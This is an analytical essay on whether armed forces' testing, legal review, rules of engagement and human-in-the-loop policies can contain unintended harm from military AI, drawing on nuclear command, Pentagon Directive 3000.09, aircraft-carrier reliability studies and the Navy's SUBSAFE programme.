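# Does Military Caution Prevent Unintended Consequences from AI Systems?

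## What military caution consists of and what it is meant to prevent

Military caution is the set of habits, rules and offices that make an armed force slow down, test and ask permission before it uses a weapon, and answer for errors afterward. Armed forces developed it over generations of handling explosives, aircraft and warships, and, after 1945, nuclear arms. It is meant to prevent unintended consequences, meaning harm that nobody in command intended. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence into weapons, intelligence analysis and office work, and analysts disagree about whether existing caution will contain the risks AI brings.

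The political scientist Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that militaries "want their systems to work". A system with large safety flaws does not work well, so commanders have their own reasons to test it strictly. They also dislike losing control of a conflict. Horowitz presents the opposite argument too, and grants that, at least for nuclear forces, there is no evidence yet to decide between them. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues against the view that militaries will be cautious in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), because rivalry rewards early fielding, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the harm when systems fail, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding the faults. On this account, the pressures that make a hospital slow to adopt new software are weak in an armed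 force and sometimes speed adoption instead.

Horowitz and Sullivan disagree partly because they are writing about different systems. Horowitz writes mostly about nuclear warning and command, where a mistaken launch would be catastrophic for the side that made it. Sullivan writes about targeting software and commercial AI models, where the institution that makes the mistake often suffers little from it. Both could be right about their own cases. They also cite different evidence of military intentions. Horowitz cites the 2022 American pledge to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, while Sullivan cites the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, in which officials rank the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

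### The stages a new weapon passes through

A hypothetical gun protects an air base from small drones and can pick its own targets. A military that follows its own rules would apply eight kinds of caution to it, roughly in this order.

Before the gun exists, officers write requirements for what it must hit, in what weather, at what range and how often it may fail. The requirements are meant to prevent a weapon from being designed for the wrong job or without stated limits. If the officers forget that friendly helicopters also land at the base, no engineer has a duty to make the gun tell a helicopter from a drone, and no tester has a duty to check that it can.

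Test and evaluation is how a military checks, before and after fielding, that a system works safely and as required. Engineers first confirm that the parts meet the specification. Ordinary soldiers then operate the system in conditions close to those in the field, preferably overseen by an office independent of the programme's managers. These trials should catch faults in the machine, as well as weapons that work on the test range but fail in real use. Software that learns from data is harder to test because trials cannot cover every situation. Horowitz counts the difficulty of validating such software as a key obstacle to its adoption in critical American systems, so to that extent caution is already delaying its use.

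Lawyers then review the weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The review is meant to stop a military from fielding a weapon that soldiers cannot aim at a military target alone, or that causes needless suffering. Lawyers rely on test results, so their legal opinion also misses whatever the tests missed.

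Training is meant to prevent errors by operators who do not know a machine's limits. One such error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for, or acting on, evidence that it is wrong. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* links automation bias to accidents, misjudgments and even unintentional conflict. Operators can also ignore a correct warning, which is no safer when a base is under drone attack.

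Rules of engagement are a commander's orders about when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. Air defenders use a short version of these rules. Under "weapons free" they may shoot at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. Such rules keep a lawful, working weapon from firing in the wrong circumstances and a nervous crew from starting a fight its government does not want.

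Militaries limit who may order forces to fire. This authority follows the chain of command, the line by which orders pass down and responsibility passes up, and a more senior person generally holds it when the possible harm is greater. In the United States, for example, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. These limits are meant to keep one person's mistake from becoming an act of the state. But asking permission takes time, and a crew may have only ten seconds to respond to an approaching drone. The commander then has to grant authority in advance, approving a type of situation without knowing the individual target.

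After something goes wrong, a military investigates the cause so that it does not repeat the mistake. Many air forces run one inquiry into a crash that shields witnesses so that they will talk about safety problems, and another that can assign blame. Both inquiries depend on records. Sarah Kreps (2025) argues in *AI on the Frontline* that AI makes accountability harder when nobody has logged which version of a model produced a recommendation, what evidence it used and what confidence threshold applied. She wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include that information.

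Discipline comes last and can mean a reprimand, the loss of a command or a court martial. It deters carelessness and disobedience. It applies to fewer cases than it appears to, because a crew that followed its training and believed a plausible reading on a screen may have done nothing punishable. Discipline can also teach people to hide small errors, which is why there are safety inquiries shielded from disciplinary proceedings.

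### Four kinds of unintended consequence

These stages guard against different harms. An accident, in the narrow sense, occurs when a machine does something nobody ordered. In 1967 an electrical surge fired a rocket across the deck of the American carrier *Forrestal*, and the fire that followed killed 134 sailors. Requirements and testing are the main defences against such accidents, because there is no decision to fire that a rule or a commander could correct.

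Fratricide is the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake. Somebody has usually decided to shoot, or to let a machine shoot, at the wrong target, as when an American Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado jet in 2003 and killed both of its crew. The mistaken killing of civilians often happens the same way. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kreps writes that investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification.

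Inadvertent escalation occurs when a party's actions make a conflict wider or more violent in a way it did not intend or foresee. The best-known example is a near miss. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. If he had reported the attack as real, they might have launched missiles, believing they were retaliating. Escalation differs from the other kinds of unintended consequence because the harm depends on what an adversary does next, which a military's own testers and lawyers cannot control.

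A single event can belong to more than one kind, since an airliner shot down by mistake may also bring two countries closer to war. The four kinds do not include civilian deaths that a commander foresees and accepts in order to strike a military target. The commander has made a choice, right or wrong, and better testing would not have prevented those deaths.

### Three types of military AI

"Military AI" covers very different systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by use and argues that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. Three types are enough to discuss caution.

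An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The gun at the air base is one. Wood and colleagues also discuss munitions that guide themselves through the last stretch of flight after losing contact with their operator, and swarms that act together. The worry with all of these is that an error could cause an explosion before anyone can step in. The Pentagon has a directive specifically for autonomous weapons.

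A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, at first with hand-written decision trees and now increasingly with models trained on data. Palantir's MetaConstellation, an example from Wood and colleagues, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social media posts, and the company says it can alert a user when chosen conditions occur. A person must approve before any weapon fires, but that person may not really be checking. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

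General language models, the technology behind commercial chatbots, are the newest kind of military AI and by far the most widespread. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that 1.5 million personnel were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December 2025. Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026) puts that at roughly 43% of a workforce of about 3.5 million. Later counts are higher but inconsistent. On September 22 another official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's portal for these models, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). A day later the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, cited up to 2 million weekly users, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Weekly users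 cannot outnumber the people who have ever logged in, so at least one of these figures is inaccurate, and all of them come from officials with a programme to promote. Still, gaining well over a million users in under a year is very fast for a department known for slow procurement.

Most of this use is clerical. Michael's example was a report to Congress that once took 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. The likely harm there is a false statement in a document, which is much less serious than a weapons error. But a system's type depends on how it is used, not on the product. A model that summarises travel rules becomes a decision-support system if an intelligence officer asks it which building matters most. Mazol said the department would put the same class of models on its secret and top-secret networks, and Sullivan notes reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's language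 model, as they began operations against Iran in February 2026.

A system's type also affects how many of the eight stages it goes through. A gun should go through all of them. Lawyers disagree about whether the review of new weapons covers decision-support software, since it doesn't fire anything. Language models can reach a unit without going through the early stages. Kreps describes units adopting commercial or open-source tools on their own, for instance to draft intelligence summaries, without formal acquisition, so nobody has written a requirement or run a trial. She also describes Delta, Ukraine's battlefield data system, whose developers sent out changes within days while units were fighting. These changes are authorized and probably save lives, but units may no longer be using the version that testers approved.

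### Dividing the question

We can be confident that caution prevents unintended consequences from military AI only if the caution is present, works where it is present, and carries over to AI. Each of these conditions may hold for some systems and not others.

Caution is present only if somebody is doing the work that the rules require. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department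 told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, adds that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its department-wide testing of major weapons and its assessment of risks to civilians. The staffing figures cover only one small office, and weapons programmes have their own testers and lawyers. The figures are therefore stronger evidence about language models than about weapons, because an office of this kind may provide most of the caution applied to language models.

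It is harder to establish whether caution works, because prevented accidents leave few traces. The crew of the *Vincennes* had rules of engagement and a captain with authority to fire, yet the ship shot down an airliner and killed 290 people. But one failure is not enough to calculate a failure rate, and nobody can count the airliners that the same rules saved. Even Horowitz, who makes the hopeful case, allows that the elaborate systems countries use to govern nuclear weapons may fail to lower the chance of an accident, or may raise it, though he argues that inattention would not be the reason.

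Habits that work for artillery and aircraft might not suit software that learns. Horowitz observes that there have been too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so developers would have to use simulated data, and flaws in the simulation would pass into the system. Operators who believe the machine is better than it is will look less hard for its mistakes. Horowitz also gives reasons to expect improvement. Tired, angry or undertrained people make lethal errors too, and detecting a missile faster could give a leader more time to think. In his account, people tend to trust a new technology more than its performance warrants at first, and less than it warrants later. If that is right, the same approval procedure could be weak protection in the first years of a system's use and adequate later, once its operators have seen it fail.

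## The case that military caution contains the risk

The hopeful case rests on self-interest, so it does not depend on officers being unusually wise or humane. A commander whose missile battery shoots down friendly aircraft loses the aircraft and can no longer rely on the battery. Horowitz argues that militaries want systems that work. If so, safety and effectiveness are largely the same goal, and the tests a military runs for its own benefit also protect other people.

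Leaders also want to control how a conflict escalates, which means being able to wait, stop or go further in a crisis. A machine that fires under preset rules takes those choices away. Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear war skip this point. They describe the dangers of fully automated early warning without explaining why a military would want it. The wish for control also gives commanders a reason to train warning crews against automation bias, since a crew that repeats whatever the screen shows has in effect handed the decision to the machine.

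The last step in the argument is that software that learns is hard to validate, which is already delaying its use. Horowitz concludes from this that the most dangerous case is a system that is good enough to excite people but still has large reliability problems. Accidents become less likely if AI improves quickly, because the systems are better, and also if it improves slowly, because officers can see that the systems are not ready.

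Some military AI is arguably in that middle range now. Anthropic, which supplies the Pentagon, is unusual among suppliers in having less confidence in its product than its customer does. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the two have quarrelled because Anthropic considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

Horowitz himself raises the objection that armed forces also want secure computer networks, yet live with well-known security holes. He answers that an insecure network works well until somebody attacks it, while an algorithm can fail without an enemy's involvement because its training data were thin or someone used it for the wrong job. This is persuasive for systems in daily use, where faults show up quickly, but weaker for a system that waits years for the event it was built to handle. A warning algorithm that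 could not recognise a real attack might appear to work until the attack came, much as an insecure network does.

### Why confidence in retaliation matters

Horowitz expects some nuclear states to be more careful than others, and he stresses how much each state trusts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government with missile submarines that no enemy can find gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system, because it can wait to see whether an attack is real. The incentive to automate is stronger for a government that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike.

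The Soviet Union had that fear. Accounts of Perimeter, its Cold War launch system, differ, but in most of them the system would detect an attack, check for a response from the General Staff and, if none came, pass launch authority to local commanders. More recently, Vladimir Putin has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz links this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, and he suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be similarly tempted. He concedes that Russia is a large exception to his claim that most countries will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons.

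American caution is reassuring only about American systems. A false alarm in the least secure nuclear state could still start a war that involves everyone else.

AI might also weaken the confidence that makes states careful. If drones and sensors could continuously track a state's mobile missile launchers and submarines, that state could no longer count on being able to retaliate. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. Launchers move between the time a sensor finds them and the time a weapon arrives, and small underwater drones have trouble with power and communication. If he is wrong, though, one country's success at tracking these forces would give another country a reason to automate its launch procedures.

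He suspects that autocracies will run greater risks too, because a ruler who distrusts his soldiers may prefer machines that cannot refuse an order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts nearly the opposite, arguing that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up an important decision. China reserves launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The two accounts are compatible, because a ruler can keep the launch decision for himself and still want to automate everything between his order and the missile, which would remove the people who might question a mistaken order.

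### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

An armed force can want a reliable system and be wrong about whether it has one. Horowitz models this as a gap that opens and later closes between users' beliefs about a technology and its real performance.

In the first period, users overrate the technology and stop looking for its errors. He attributes the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, for example, to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. He thinks AI is most likely to do harm in this period, because a government might trust an algorithm with early warning too soon, or overestimate its surveillance and take chances in a crisis.

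In the second case, the technology keeps improving but users have lost faith in it, sometimes after accidents. Union generals in the American Civil War stuck to muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, and research suggests that their army fought worse as a result. In a survey from about a decade ago, soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. In nuclear warning, if a good algorithm could expose a false alarm, officers would be less safe ignoring it than heeding it. Still, Horowitz allows that a little excess doubt might help guard against automation bias.

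Calibration comes last, when experience has brought people's beliefs about AI into line with how it performs. Training can speed this up. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, and many of the Pentagon's new users of commercial models are presumably at about that level.

The model is a sketch, as its author says, and some technologies never go through the cycle. Nobody has measured where a given military system stands on the curve. The model also seems to depend on a technology staying the same long enough for people to learn its limits. A soldier who learned a rifle's faults in 1861 could still use that knowledge in 1863. But companies now replace language models every few months, and what an operator learns about one version's failures may not apply to the next. A force could return to the overconfident stage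 with each update.

Horowitz associates militaries' natural caution with the period of distrust, but he thinks the risk of harm is greatest before then. If accidents help make users cautious, then caution does more to prevent repeated mistakes than first ones.

### Data and judgment in war

The political scientist Jon Lindsay also expects slow adoption, mainly because he thinks ambitious military automation will not work very well. He developed the argument with the economist Avi Goldfarb in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) and extended it alone in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). They argue that current AI automates prediction, which means using available information to fill in what is missing. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Somebody has to supply that judgment, as well as the data behind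 the forecast. As AI makes prediction easier, both the judgment and the data become more valuable.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by whether the data are good and whether the goal is clear. When both are true, a military can automate the decision. When the data are good but people disagree about the goal, machines can predict and people should decide. When neither is true, the whole task should stay with people. The worrying combination is a clear goal with poor data, which Goldfarb and Lindsay call premature automation. Commanders know what they want, but the machine's answer may be wrong.

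Militaries seldom have good data or agreed goals in war. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and enemies change their behaviour to defeat whatever worked last time. Governments, services and allies disagree about aims and about which targets are legitimate. Lindsay finds that war complicates all eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for successful machine learning. Even tolerance for error, which looks like the easiest condition to meet, is much lower in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation than in an ordinary bombardment.

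His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel. In his published reasons, he argued that programmers would have to guess the characteristics of enemy missiles and decoys, and could never test the software under realistic conditions. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and technicians left debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. But a missile defence system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

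Lindsay therefore expected AI to spread first through logistics, administration and other work that resembles civilian office work. Pentagon staff do use language models mostly for clerical tasks, but combat fits his expectation less well. He joked in 2023 that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that in early 2026 AI-assisted systems helped American forces move fast enough to claim more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. A Ukrainian drone developer has also claimed that ten drones, cut off from their operators, found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own.

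These cases show that ambitious automation has not stalled everywhere, but they do not refute Lindsay's theory. Much of targeting is a bureaucratic process of lists, images and approvals, which is the kind of work Lindsay thought machines could take on, and the Ukrainian claim is a single report from an interested party. The cases also show a difference between Lindsay's argument and the argument from caution. A project that fails because of poor data harms few people if its managers cancel it, but if they field it anyway, the poor data can cause an accident.

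Lindsay argues that even successful automation creates new problems. Units need people to clean data, repair connections and negotiate for access to other agencies' classified information, so a force that depends on AI relies more heavily on its staff than before. Real software contains many interlocking loops, and it can be hard to tell which one the "human in the loop" should be in. Enemies will try to corrupt the data or shift the fighting to places and targets the system was not trained for. They may also attack civilians or prolong a war, because destroying robots reveals little about how much suffering the other side will bear. The usual trials would probably miss these effects, since every weapon could meet its specification while the organisation around it became harder to run and the war lasted longer.

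### Directive 3000.09 as caution in writing

The Pentagon first issued its rules for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, and the latest public revision dates from January 2023. Horowitz held a senior Pentagon post for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, so he has firsthand knowledge of this system but may also be biased in its favor.

The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. What is appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve each shot, although many people believe the directive requires it. Testers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or prompt the operator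 for further instructions. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear way to switch the weapon off. If machine learning changes how the system behaves, testers must examine it again.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must agree before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

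Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles and drones
- similar weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

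Cyber tools and mines fall outside the directive altogether.

The hypothetical gun at the air base, supervised by a soldier, would therefore skip the senior review but still need testing and a legal review. The exemption makes some sense, because militaries have used such defences for decades and the crew may have only seconds to respond. But long familiarity with these weapons has not made them safe. Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems of this general type, were involved in two of the best-known mistaken shootdowns.

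Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon under the directive, so it does not need the senior review either. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised this gap in a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, asking how a new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from the recommendations of decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that even the category of autonomous weapons is unsettled. This matters because officials review only the weapons that somebody has classified as autonomous.

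Gallego was responding to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, in which Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, respect for the chain of command and commanders who remain accountable. It also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so its effect will depend largely on which barriers officials consider unnecessary. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that a major change in policy could follow. Gallego feared that a hurried update would weaken the reviews and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

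The deadline fell on September 3, and there is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text is the latest version outsiders can assess. Congress may add its own limits. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly put a provision in the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a panel's approval of such rules in July, but this approval does not make them law.

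Other recent documents show officials preparing for more autonomy while still writing cautious rules. According to NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to envisage systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. New software rules that took effect in September require developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A department can sincerely pursue both autonomy and caution, but its rules matter only if staff have the time and authority to apply them.

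### Promises about nuclear weapons

Caution looks strongest in the nuclear field. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the pledge covers the warnings and advice that come before a launch order as well as the order itself. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, and not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2025 also calls for human involvement. Britain and France have made similar statements. Horowitz does not list Russia among the states that have done so, which is consistent with his argument about insecure nuclear powers.

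AI Frontiers explains the agreement between Biden and Xi by suggesting that neither leader would ever have considered letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If so, the agreement only records a preference they already had. That is still good news, and the preference will probably last longer than a reluctant concession would. But a posture review binds nobody once policy changes, and outsiders cannot inspect the software in another country's command centre.

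The American decision about the B-21 bomber is better evidence in one respect, because it affected an actual weapon. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, said he expected the aircraft to have a crew and that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. An uncrewed bomber might have stayed in the air much longer with refuelling. The Air Force gave up that advantage to keep a person on board to exercise judgment.

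None of this shows how much the person in the loop depends on the machine. A president could make every decision personally and still act on a false warning. AI Frontiers says that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut decision time from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten, which leaves less time to check whether a warning is real.

### Extending the argument to advanced AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument about systems much more capable than today's. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and he thought it should. He argued that a technology with that much military power needs a sane chain of command, with an elected president at the top and courts and legislators as a check. In a private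 laboratory, he argued, control would rest with a chief executive. He compared relying on start-ups to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He also thought the government would be better at protecting the technology from foreign spies.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, responded to the broader proposal for a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accepted that centralisation might improve security, but worried that it would concentrate too much power by removing the check that competing developers can place on one another. They were also unsure that it would reduce racing, because a US government project might provoke China to speed up.

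I think the more basic problem with Aschenbrenner's version is that it concerns legitimate authority, not reliability. A chain of command can stop an executive or a junior officer from misusing a powerful system, but it helps less when the system does something nobody ordered.

### Wanting reliability and judging it

Self-interest gives a military good reason to reject systems it believes are unreliable. It protects much less against systems the military wrongly believes are reliable, and not all such mistakes come from carelessness.

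One problem is the number of trials needed to rule out rare errors. If the gun at the air base goes through 300 realistic trials without hitting anything it should not, the testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials. At an error rate of 1%, a thousand engagements would produce about ten mistakes. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 clean trials, all resembling combat. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. At that pace, a fault too rare for testers to find could still kill people within a month.

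Systems that keep learning after they enter service are even harder to certify. Homeland Security News Wire notes that their certification may lose its value once they meet conditions missing from the trials, and that an enemy can deliberately distort what they observe. Directive 3000.09 calls for retesting, but a weapon that updated itself during a battle would change faster than anyone could retest it.

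Organisations can also care more about keeping a programme going than about finding out whether it works. Parnas recalled colleagues who told him they knew the missile defence software could not work but favoured continuing because the money might support good research. He thought the organisation was too busy promoting the project to judge it. The soldiers who would have depended on the software wanted it to work, but they did not decide whether the project continued.

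The Pentagon's newest approach is to judge autonomous systems by soldiers' experience with them. Project Agincourt, which it began in September 2026 to speed the adoption of these systems, will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which ones to expand and which to end, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The project's leaders promise not to declare systems "ready on paper". This should expose weapons that work only on a test range, and it brings back the repairs in the field that Parnas considered essential. It is less likely to reveal a rare error before it harms someone, and soldiers will notice a weapon's successes much sooner than a mistake it makes once in several thousand uses.

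Experience corrects false confidence better the more often a system does its real job. Drone defences can have thousands of engagements a year, and aircraft carrier crews practise dangerous work daily. A missile-warning crew has only exercises and false alarms, which can show how often the system is wrong in peacetime but reveal very little about whether it would recognise a real attack.

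## The case that dangerous military work can be done reliably

Aircraft carriers are the best-studied example of a military doing dangerous work every day with few disasters. In the mid-1980s three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn how the crews managed it. Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the US Marines, Gene Rochlin had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts studied organisational behaviour. The sociologist Charles Perrow had recently argued that accidents are normal in some complex technologies. The Berkeley group noticed that a few organisations ran hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than his theory predicted, and called them high-reliability organisations.

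The researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a California electricity company. For the carrier study, they went to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years, as Bourrier recounts in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011). One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft.

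### What the researchers saw on the carriers

The crews looked badly suited to the work. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported that almost the whole crew changed about every forty months and that about half the officers left each year. Many sailors were about twenty. The manuals covered single tasks in detail but had little on how the tasks fitted together, and nobody on board knew all of them.

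Much of the missing knowledge came from chief petty officers, long-serving enlisted specialists who moved between similar ships. Training continued even on deployment, and nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another. The researchers came to think that the turnover helped because newcomers questioned old habits and the chiefs defended them, which made crews less likely to become bored and careless.

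Despite a carrier's steep formal hierarchy, even the most junior person on the flight deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, because events there moved too fast to consult the chain of command. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for mistaken stops and often praised them publicly for correct ones. Looking back in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts describes a general pattern in which decisions follow rank during routine work but move in an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem.

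A military can give everyone the power to stop a dangerous operation and still keep strict control over who may fire, by reserving the power to start one for a few senior people.

Carrier crews caught errors mainly by listening to one another. When a jet lands, its hook catches a steel cable, and an engine below deck absorbs the pull. Sailors must set the engine for each aircraft's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook out, and one that is too light can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the four engines by hand while up to a dozen people listened on the same voice network for anything that sounded wrong.

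By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 of these landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had destroyed an aircraft. Veterans guessed that the whole American fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues used this to estimate an error rate of about one in a million. The estimate depends on memory. Because crews did not document the errors they corrected in time, it measures how often the cross-checks failed, and there is no record of how often they were needed.

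The researchers also saw how easily a ship could lose some of this reliability. To save money, the Navy shortened one carrier's pre-deployment training by two weeks. The crew had to finish learning during a difficult exercise. They succeeded, but the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

### SUBSAFE and the loss of the *Thresher*

The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is stronger evidence because records exist from before and after a change in practice. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. It was the first nuclear submarine lost at sea, according to NAVSEA, the command that oversees the design and maintenance of Navy ships.

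Nobody knows exactly why *Thresher* sank, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were weak. The Navy believes at least one failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

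The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The programme is narrowly meant to keep water out of a submarine and get her back to the surface if water comes in. Other offices handle fires, weapons and reactors. Certification covers the design, materials, construction and tests. The Navy requires written evidence of each job, such as a record of a weld or pressure test, signed by the worker responsible. It cannot certify the submarine without that evidence, however good the work was. The records stay on file for the submarine's life, and anyone who later opens a certified system must document how they restored it.

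Three separate offices share control. One sets the technical requirements, another manages the submarine's construction and budget, and a third audits compliance. Any of them can halt certification until the others resolve its concern. The Navy reviews the evidence before sea trials and again before it allows unrestricted operations.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost roughly 13 more by the admiral's 2003 testimony, but it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The Navy counts *Scorpion* separately because it was not SUBSAFE-certified and the evidence suggested a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. As of 2003, the Navy had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

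Leaving *Scorpion* out is fair if the question is whether certified submarines sink. Excluding her because of how she was lost is less fair, since the earlier total includes losses of that sort too. Two submarines in a U.S. Navy account of past disasters, *S-51* in 1925 and *S-4* in 1927, sank after other vessels rammed them, and better pipe joints would not have prevented either collision. Even with *Scorpion* included, the annual rate of loss fell by more than 90%. Submarines and navigation also improved over those decades, so the programme probably deserves only part of the credit.

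SUBSAFE also nearly decayed in the mid-1980s, when audits turned up discrepancies and some certified components failed. A senior review found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy, which had set up an independent safety office in 1985, discovered the problem before it lost a submarine. Staff now listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened.

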